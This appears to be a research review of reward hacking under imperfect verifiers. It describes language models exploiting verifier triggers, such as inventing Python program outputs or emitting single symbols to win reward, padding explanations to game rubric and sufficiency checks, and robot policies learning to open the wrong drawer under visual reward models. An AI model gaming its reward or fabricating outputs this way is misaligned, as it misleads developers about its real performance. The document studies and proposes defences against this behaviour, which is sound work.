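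The two trigger words had very different effects because each came with a different way of answering. When the model opened with "Certainly", it usually went on to work through the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and invented the program's output, giving about −33.05 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. The verifier accepted these responses, so training reinforced the invented outputs and the model lost its ability to do the task.

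To predict which triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing it would receive from a perfect verifier. A negative value means those responses are worse than average. They then ran 51 more experiments with OLMo, each using a different three-word phrase as the trigger.

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to stop progress early, as "Certainly" had. When the conditional advantage was negative, the result depended on how common the phrase was in the initial responses. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of them and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and its true reward ended at 0.02. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial responses. The phrase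 disappeared during training, and the true reward reached 0.89. The model had probably learned to answer correctly before the phrase could spread.

A trigger that works only some of the time can be harmless. When "python" led the verifier to accept a wrong response only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that measure uses only the true reward, so it does not depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that a wrong response containing "python" earned an average reward of 0.5, while a correct response always earned 1, so once the model could solve most of the problems, solving them earned more reward than using the trigger. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, this difference in average reward was much smaller. Training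 was much slower, and the Qwen run began to collapse before partly recovering after about step 100.

Systematic false negatives did much less harm. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so it rejected nearly everything at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

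These results show that a verifier's initial J is a poor predictor of how systematic errors will affect training. Because few responses contained "python" at first, J began close to 1, but the model still collapsed. The models trained with the ban on English learned even though J began close to 0. Reducing the number of verifier errors can also make training worse. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, by allowing only those above or only those below the correct value, final accuracy was lower than with the full range.

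The same study tested whether occasional use of the perfect verifier would help. Using it once every ten steps prevented most of the performance loss from approximate answers and "Certainly", but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. Because the flawed verifier then accepted every answer, all further learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier.

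The broad pattern held with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. The outcome also depends on what a model already tends to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word "python" during training, so the verifier flaw involving that word had no effect on it.

### A fine-tuned judge on mathematics

Verifiers used in practice have unintentional flaws. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker with versions that added a judge model. The judge checked only the responses that the rules had rejected, so it could accept correct answers in unusual formats but could also accept wrong ones.

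Huang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge, both as it was and after fine-tuning on verification examples. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge rescued from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. Roughly one in six responses in this test was correct, so these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 5% for both versions and a J of about 0.44 before fine-tuning and 0.57 after. The fine-tuned judge was clearly better by these measures.

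| Verifier | Best average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0% |
| Rules and original judge | 57.3% |
| Rules and fine-tuned judge | 55.6% |

To detect exploitation, the researchers had GPT-4o score responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, using the reference answers. GPT-4o's verdicts had agreed closely with human ones on a separate set of 1,000 ordinary responses. In training with the rules alone or with the original judge, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score. With the fine-tuned judge, the two diverged at around step 450, when the training reward jumped. GPT-4o's score later fell steeply, and accuracy on the tests collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long, meaningless text.

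The table gives the best checkpoint of each run, so it leaves out this collapse. A developer without GPT-4o's scores or the test results could have mistaken the jump in reward for progress.

It is less clear why the policy did not exploit the original judge. Simple planted patterns fooled that judge too in separate tests, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find them. A stronger policy might therefore exploit a judge that appeared safe with a weaker one. The researchers also trained with a judge that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. The reward from this judge stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout training, and accuracy did not collapse.

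Chance also affects whether a policy finds a flaw. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, five of ten otherwise identical runs against one judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

### Weak and strong verifiers on open questions

Questions in medicine and science often have no single correct answer. For each such question, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and use a judge model to check which criteria a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

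Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as a reference. Like the gold reward model in the previous section, the panel is a learned standard with its own errors, though using three model families makes it less dependent on any one model's biases.

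On the untrained policy's medical responses, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%. The weak verifier wrongly accepted 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The formula for J uses the share of unmet criteria accepted and the share of met criteria rejected, so these figures cannot be substituted into it.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. They measured the share of this new credit, by rubric weight, that went to criteria all three panel members rejected. This share probably understates how much credit was wrong, because it leaves out criteria that only one or two members rejected.

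| Verifier used in training | New credit rejected by the panel, medicine | New credit rejected by the panel, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A verifier that wrongly accepted about a tenth of all criteria before training was wrong about most of the gains it later credited to the policy. The training reward rose sharply with the weak verifier while the panel's score levelled off, but the two stayed close together with the strong verifier.

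The ordering was the same on HealthBench, an outside test of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the kinds of mistakes were similar. Both gave full credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the responses never stated, and accepted related ideas in place of the required ones.

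Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning signal that requires no stronger judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This difference should shrink as the policy learns what the rubrics require. In all four runs, the difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the weak verifiers' reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

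A more accurate verifier cannot correct an incomplete rubric. The panel compared the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the original model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content, so adding material was an easy way to gain reward.

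The study trained each configuration only once, so it cannot measure how much the results vary by chance. However, wrongly credited criteria also rose in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak verifier on medical questions.

### A task with an exact true reward

GPT-4o and the three-model panel are both imperfect references. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly, even for the quality of an explanation.

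The model explains the decisions of access gates, which are short programs that allow or block an AI agent's request to use a tool. A gate uses ten features of the request, such as the user's role, the target website and any earlier violations. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to check every one.

This lets the computer find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision, which is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does so if any member is removed. For example, if a gate blocks every request by an intern to reach a public website, the user's role and the target together form a minimal sufficient reason for blocking such a request, as long as neither alone would guarantee the block.

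A program identifies which features an explanation cites and computes

precision = share of the cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason

recall = largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites

true score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It subtracts a penalty if the explanation is too long or names the wrong decision.

#### Seven ways to degrade the verifier

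Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of flawed verifier, each with one change to the exact one:

- **Outcome only:** checks that the explanation names the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- **Sufficiency:** scores how nearly the cited features guarantee the decision.
- **Recall only:** ignores precision.
- **Noise:** randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited.
- **Coarse categories:** treats related features as the same.
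- **Outdated rules:** uses a version of the gate with one rule missing.
- **Judge model:** has a language model identify the cited features.

Before training a policy, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. They wrote explanations with known true scores, paired ones whose scores differed, and counted each tie as half an error. Selection error is 0 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. They also measured whether each verifier underrated the explanations on average or overrated them, which they call optimism.

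They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps with each verifier, while the exact verifier scored every response in the background. The model had already learned from example explanations and started with a true score of 0.731. The table gives the final true scores on 96 requests to gates that the model had never seen, with two scores where there were two runs.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Average overrating | Final true score |
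|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | 0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
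| Judge model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

#### Padding and the other three outcomes

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with the sufficiency verifier. Citing every feature always guarantees the decision, so this verifier does not penalize extra features. In one late explanation, the model cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, which gives a true score of 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier gave it a perfect 1.

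In the first sufficiency run, the proxy score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, so the proxy gap was 0.273. The control runs, trained on the exact reward, averaged about 0.87, so the shortfall was about 0.20. Comparing the policy only with its own starting point would show a loss of 0.064, less than a third of the shortfall. The recall-only verifier had a similar effect. Explanations in these runs did not become unusually long, so monitoring length would have missed the padding.

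The true score hardly changed during training with the outcome-only verifier, ending at 0.714. Nearly every explanation already named the right decision, so all eight responses in a group usually received the same reward. In 137 of 150 steps, the advantages were all zero and the model learned nothing. This run had a large proxy gap and a shortfall of about 0.16, even though the model had not exploited the verifier.

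Noise weakened the training signal, though a rate of 5% did little harm. At 15%, noise changed at least one of the ten features in about 80% of explanations, and the final true score was below the starting score. The verifier scored the resulting policies below their true scores, so the proxy gap was negative.

Coarse categories, outdated rules and the judge model did little or no harm. The verifier with outdated rules scored explanations far too low but usually ranked them correctly, and the advantage depends on score differences within a group. One of the two runs with coarse categories finished 0.065 below the control average, a slightly larger loss than the researchers had predicted. The two control runs differed by 0.067, so the loss may be due to chance.

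#### What selection error predicts

Selection error predicts damage better than the size of a verifier's errors does, but it is not enough alone. The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error but did less damage than sufficiency, because the model rarely received any update from it. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply selection error by the share of steps that produced an update. In their formula, each unit of this product lowers the true score 2.3 times as much with an optimistic verifier as with a pessimistic one.

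That ratio does not measure the total damage. The sufficiency verifier and the 15% noise had almost the same selection error, about 0.2, and almost the same shortfall, between 0.19 and 0.23. The optimistic verifier caused its damage in roughly half as many updates. For a developer with a fixed number of training steps, the two were about equally harmful. They differed in proxy gap, which was strongly positive with padding and negative with noise.

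#### What failed to replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with separately written training code, two models and several settings. The sufficiency verifier again overrated its policies, and citation counts rose in every run. The verifier's shortfall was positive in all ten runs and more than two standard errors above zero in seven, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original two runs.

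None of the explanations tested for the smaller effect, including the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and longer training, accounted for it. A better starting policy did increase the damage in one case, with Phi-3.5-mini, where further training on examples before reinforcement learning raised the shortfall from 0.017 to 0.087. The coefficients in the damage formula also changed. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm how much more.

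The model kept padding its answers on real access rules. On five held-out public rule sets, it cited nearly every relevant feature, but its precision was close to the lowest of any model tested. It still had the highest combined true score, 0.779, although the differences between models were within the margin of error. A program can compute this score exactly, but the score hardly penalises padding where most features are relevant.

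### Good enough or destructive

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about noisy verifiers. Plesner and colleagues argue that an imperfect verifier is good enough. In their programming experiments, the best result stayed within 2 points of training without errors when they reversed the rewards for every response in up to 15% of groups. Zhu and Kang (2026) conclude that noisy data is destructive, and argue that earlier work overstated models' tolerance for it because some reference answers assumed to be wrong were correct. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, 16.4% of the answers in one such set were correct.

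After rechecking the data, Zhu and Kang trained models on reference answers that were actually wrong, taken from the models' own mistakes. When every reference answer was wrong, average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 9.8 points lower than with correct answers. Training algorithms designed to cope with noise did no better than basic GRPO.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the type of error. Random false positives reward no consistent behaviour, but with a wrong reference answer, the verifier rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it and always rejects the correct answer. When the wrong answer comes from the model itself, the model is already likely to give it. But each wrong reference answer affects only one question, so it doesn't give the model a trick that works everywhere, like "python". This may be why accuracy fell by about 10 points instead of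 collapsing.

False positives can also be harmless if the policy does not learn to produce more of them. In another study from the survey, incomplete test suites raised the training reward on programming tasks by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out tasks hardly changed, and the policy did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs that passed.

The harm from verifier errors depends on the model and training setup as well as the type of error. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, purely random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending partly on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, both of which can turn slower learning into a worse final result. They also lacked a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test. Arunkumar and colleagues saw a similar interaction between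 errors and training settings. Before they limited the size of updates and changed other settings, the 15% noise reduced the true score to 0.083, and one run with the exact reward fell to 0.401.

There is also reason to doubt some of the evidence that training tolerates verifier errors. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, although J was zero and the policy should have learned nothing. The reason is still disputed, but the model may have seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so high scores after noisy training may partly reflect what these models had already learned.

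The type of error also determines which remedies work. A developer who knows how often a verifier rejects correct answers can compensate by correcting the training update. With one verifier that rejected certain formats, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. The same correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers, even when it used the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of it against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

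## Robots trained on a visual reward and on the simulator's own verdict

Each success classifier described earlier served a single robot task, and each new task required new examples. Newer visual reward models score how well a video fulfils a written instruction, so developers can use one frozen model to train policies for many tasks.

### General-purpose visual rewards

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, fine-tuned two vision-language models, which process images and text together, to rate a robot's finished attempt at a task from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). Public robot recordings show mostly successes, so the researchers turned some into failures by cutting the video short or changing only the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. The larger model, RoboReward-8B, was off by 0.67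 points on average over 2,831 attempts with human-checked labels, the smallest error of the 22 models compared.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks. The reward came from RoboReward-8B, from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, or from a person who judged each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward used in training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
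|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person's verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training on rewards from RoboReward-8B gave a lower success rate than training on the person's verdict, by 25 percentage points on the first task and 10 on the second, though 10 points is only two trials. Among its errors, Gemini gave a score of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. When the researchers asked Gemini to describe the first video, it included a grasp that never happened.

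*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on more than a million recordings. The model estimates the robot's progress at every frame and the probability that the task is complete. During training it also learns to pick the better of two videos. In some pairs, one video shows a different task from the one in the instruction. That video has a target progress of zero, so the model should learn not to reward a robot for doing the wrong task well.

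Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on a robot arm that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. The reward model also determined when an attempt counted as a success. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. During training, RoboReward counted 51 attempts as successes, but 45 were false positives, often because the robot had handled another object. Robometer counted 18, all correctly.

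In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. It often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave these attempts the maximum score. The policy trained on RoboReward never improved on its initial success rate of 20%, while the one trained on Robometer reached 70%.

In the bowl task, success rose by 35 points with RoboReward even though most of the successes it counted were false, so a rising success rate is weak evidence that a reward model is sound. Robometer's perfect record in that task came from a scene where the bowl was easy to tell apart from the other objects.

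### The middle drawer and the upper drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer on tasks where the wrong object closely resembles the right one. In the first, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if the attempt does not succeed and the robot opens the upper drawer by more than 20 mm. A program determines these outcomes from the simulator's internal state, which the reward model never receives.

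Luo and colleagues started with a policy trained only on demonstrations and fine-tuned it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. In some runs, the reward was the probability of success that a frozen copy of Robometer estimated from eight frames of each attempt. The oracle-trained controls received the simulator's measure of task completion, which is how far the middle drawer opened as a fraction of 54 mm. A second set of runs used RoboReward-8B. A third used Liang and colleagues' published recipe for Robometer, which subtracts a penalty for every step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6.

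Before training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table shows the changes in percentage points after training, measured on the same 512 random seeds, with 95% intervals. For slightly asymmetric intervals, it gives the wider side.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
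| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Task completion (control) | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in each of the five Robometer runs. Wrong-object failures were 9.2 ± 3.8 points higher than in the control runs. Luo and colleagues then added three runs per reward, and the difference over all eight was 8.3 ± 3.3 points. The difference was 5.3 ± 2.8 points with another drawer layout and starting policy. That policy had already trained on rewards from both Robometer and RoboReward-8B, so this test is less clean.

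### Why rising success concealed the fault

The true return rose, unlike in the earlier cases of reward hacking, so a developer who checked only for a falling success rate would have found nothing wrong.

The other usual measures show only weak signs of a problem. Over all eight runs per reward, the shortfall in success was 4.5 ± 3.3 points, which a developer could not have seen without the control runs. Robometer's score is a success probability, so it has the same scale as the success rate. In the first five runs, its average rose from 0.32 to about 0.46 while the success rate rose from 0.17 to 0.27, so the proxy gap grew only from about 0.15 to 0.18.

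A success rate counts every failure as zero, whether the robot stops short of the cabinet or opens the wrong drawer. In the second layout, Luo and colleagues compared each policy's attempts on the same seeds before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had first failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly taught the robot to finish opening a drawer, but it often opened the wrong one.

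Counting only failures also leaves out attempts in which the robot opens both drawers. When Luo and colleagues counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm, the increase was 15.7 points under Robometer and 5.0 under the control reward.

The behaviour carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues tested the starting policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three control policies trained on task completion on a Franka arm, without further training. Each condition had 120 trials. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% with the Robometer policies and 10.0% with the control policies. The Robometer rate was 14.2 points higher than the control rate, with an interval from about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% with the starting policy to 17.5% with the Robometer policies and 20.0% with the control policies, so the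 success rate alone did not reveal the problem on the robot either.

### Why the classifier looked accurate

A classifier's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but it was 0.539, little better than chance, when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

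The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − w) × (AUROC against other failures)

Here w is the proportion of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy had 72 such failures out of 424, so w was 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against wrong-object failures and 0.914 against the others, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The second layout came closer to this extreme. Across all the attempts that Luo and colleagues collected there, the AUROC was 0.813, but against wrong-object failures it was 0.372, so a wrong-object failure usually outscored a success.

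Reports on newer models still rely on such averages. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.993 for a robot success classifier on new attempts by a familiar robot and 0.890 on unfamiliar robots and laboratories, but does not test the classifier as a reward for training policies. Neither figure shows how the classifier scores a rare failure that looks like a success.

Lee and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy correlated closely with the success of the policies trained on it. In simulation, the correlation was 0.83, much higher than Shang and colleagues found for language models. The reward models in this comparison were mostly checkpoints from different stages of the same training, so they probably differed widely in quality. The drawer experiment is consistent with this correlation, because a more accurate reward model can raise the success rate further and still encourage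 a kind of failure that the success rate doesn't distinguish from others.

Luo and colleagues scored the same drawer videos again with different instructions to find out why Robometer's scores had been wrong. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while the original wrong-object failures, which had opened the top drawer, averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores thus reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B's scores had the same flaw. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on failures in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

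### Which outcomes become more common

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, given in the first section, also predicts which outcomes training will favour. When the penalty's weight b is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and

growth rate of an outcome = average score of that outcome − average score of all attempts

The growth rate is the proportional change in how often an outcome occurs for a small increase in 1/b. On the starting policy's attempts at the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. Subtracting the overall average gives growth rates of 0.32 for successes, 0.29 for wrong-object failures and −0.14 for other failures. Wrong-object failures score slightly below successes but still become more common, because both score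 far above the failures they replace.

Stronger optimisation favours whatever scores highest. Luo and colleagues showed this in a more restricted experiment, where training could only change how often the policy used each of 24 fixed noise patterns to generate its actions. In one run on the drawer task, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. This is the more familiar form of reward hacking, and someone tracking the success rate would have noticed it.

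Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training run in the restricted experiment, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. The formula gives only a rough estimate for the fully trained policies. In the main Robometer study, it predicted an increase of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the average increase over all eight runs was 10.2 points. The calculation reweights behaviour the starting policy already shows, but full training can also produce new behaviour.

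### Predictions on a stacking task

Luo and colleagues came up with this explanation after seeing the main drawer result, so they tested it on a second task, fixing their predictions before training began. The robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube beside it. A wrong-object failure is an attempt that stacks the decoy instead.

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked each cube equally often. It chose a cube mostly by position, so swapping the cubes mostly swapped which one it stacked. Because stacking the decoy more often meant stacking the target less often, Luo and colleagues compared the scores of these two outcomes with each other instead of with the average score of all attempts.

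When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. The rule therefore predicted more wrong-object stacks when the decoy was in that position and fewer when the target was. In a third arrangement, the decoy was always in the second position, but training alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one. Stacks of the blue decoy scored very low, and the policy used the same position preference with either decoy, so the rule predicted that the policy would learn to prefer the first position, which held the target.

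| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted change in wrong-object stacks | Before training | After training on Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | More | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Each of the three predictions held in all three of its training runs. In the first arrangement, control policies trained on the simulator's verdict stopped stacking the decoy altogether, so the difference between the two rewards was about 69 points. In the other two arrangements, Robometer raised task success to 88% and 84%. The same frozen reward model could therefore lead to near-complete failure or to good performance, depending on where the cubes stood.

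The test's accuracy also depends on the comparison chosen. In the second arrangement, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.52, below the 0.73 for stacks of the target but above the 0.34 for all attempts. The comparison used for the drawers would have wrongly flagged both this arrangement and the third. Anyone applying the rule needs to know which behaviours replace one another, which Luo and colleagues learned by studying the starting policy.

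### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a test that a developer can run before any training:

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

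The check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was correct in all nine studies of full training. Luo and colleagues had made the prediction beforehand in seven of them, but not in the two drawer studies that used Robometer's success probability as the reward. The nine studies cover only two tasks and share several starting policies, so they provide much less evidence than nine independent tests would.

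The labels can come from a simulator or from a person watching the videos. Luo and colleagues also applied the check to videos of the starting policy on the physical robot. Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 across all trials, so the check would have flagged it on real images too.

The greatest weakness is that someone has to name the failure in advance. A failure nobody thought of goes into the "other failures" category, where its high scores can go unnoticed among many low-scoring attempts. The starting policy also has to produce the failure at least once. A failure that occurs in one attempt in a thousand has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 512 attempts, yet training could still make it common.

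Watching the highest-scoring attempts would help reveal failures nobody has thought to name. When Luo and colleagues ranked nearly 21,000 attempts from the second drawer layout by Robometer's score, 13 of the top 16 were wrong-object failures. Many of those attempts came from policies that had already trained on the reward, so the pattern might be harder to spot before training.

### Re-rendering the scene

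Stopping training earlier would not have solved the problem, because successes and wrong-object failures rose together at every checkpoint in the second drawer layout. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the correct instruction made the ranking worse, because successes scored even higher under the wrong instruction.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the images given to the reward model. After each attempt, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames and returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position. They re-rendered the images and scored them with the same frozen Robometer and the original instruction. In the new images, an attempt that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have moved nothing.

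On the starting policy's attempts at the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. The check no longer flagged the reward, and training confirmed the prediction. Over three runs, success rose by 14.1 ± 4.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7, almost the same as with the control reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, wrong-object stacks disappeared and task success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the success rate was about the same as for policies trained on the ordinary Robometer reward, but wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%.

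Two controls tested simpler versions of the repair. In the first, Luo and colleagues rendered the images again without moving any objects back. The three resulting stacking policies stacked the wrong object between 47 and 91 times in 128 attempts, and a drawer policy also opened the wrong drawer more often. The repair therefore worked because it put the objects back. In the second control, an attempt earned nothing if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. Successes on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because nearly all successful attempts also nudged another drawer.

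A classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels also worked. Luo and colleagues trained a small one on 384 labelled attempts and used it as the reward in the second drawer layout. Over six runs, success rose by 15.8 ± 3.6 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added no measurable benefit. This method requires labels for each new task, which a general-purpose reward model is supposed to avoid.

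Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects that the instruction names. It also assumes that the task can be judged with everything else back in its original place. That assumption would fail for an instruction such as "clear the table", which names none of the objects the robot has to move. The reward also does not account for side effects, so an attempt that opens both drawers gets the same reward as one that opens only the middle drawer.

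## What can be proved about the gap

Before training their robots, Luo and colleagues checked only for failures that someone had already identified. A theorem could in principle rule out every failure at once. Several theorems give the conditions that the proxy, its training data or the training method would have to meet for this.

### When no policy can exploit the proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there is some pair of policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

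The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that pays 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't randomize which rooms it cleans. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

The first proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Suppose the robot instead cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing. Its proxy return rises to 0.33, but its true return falls to 0.5.

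Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens with almost any proxy. If an agent may use every policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The simplest version of the proof mixes two policies, as the robot example does:

1. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both.
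2. Consider mixtures that play the best policy with a certain probability and the worst policy otherwise. Both returns rise in a straight line with that probability.
3. Take any other policy. One mixture matches its proxy return and one matches its true return.
4. If these are different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the rewards are hackable.
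5. For an unhackable pair, the two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies alike.

This version assumes that the agent can choose between the two policies once, at the start. A longer proof covers agents that choose each action separately from fixed probabilities. It relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The result still holds when we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

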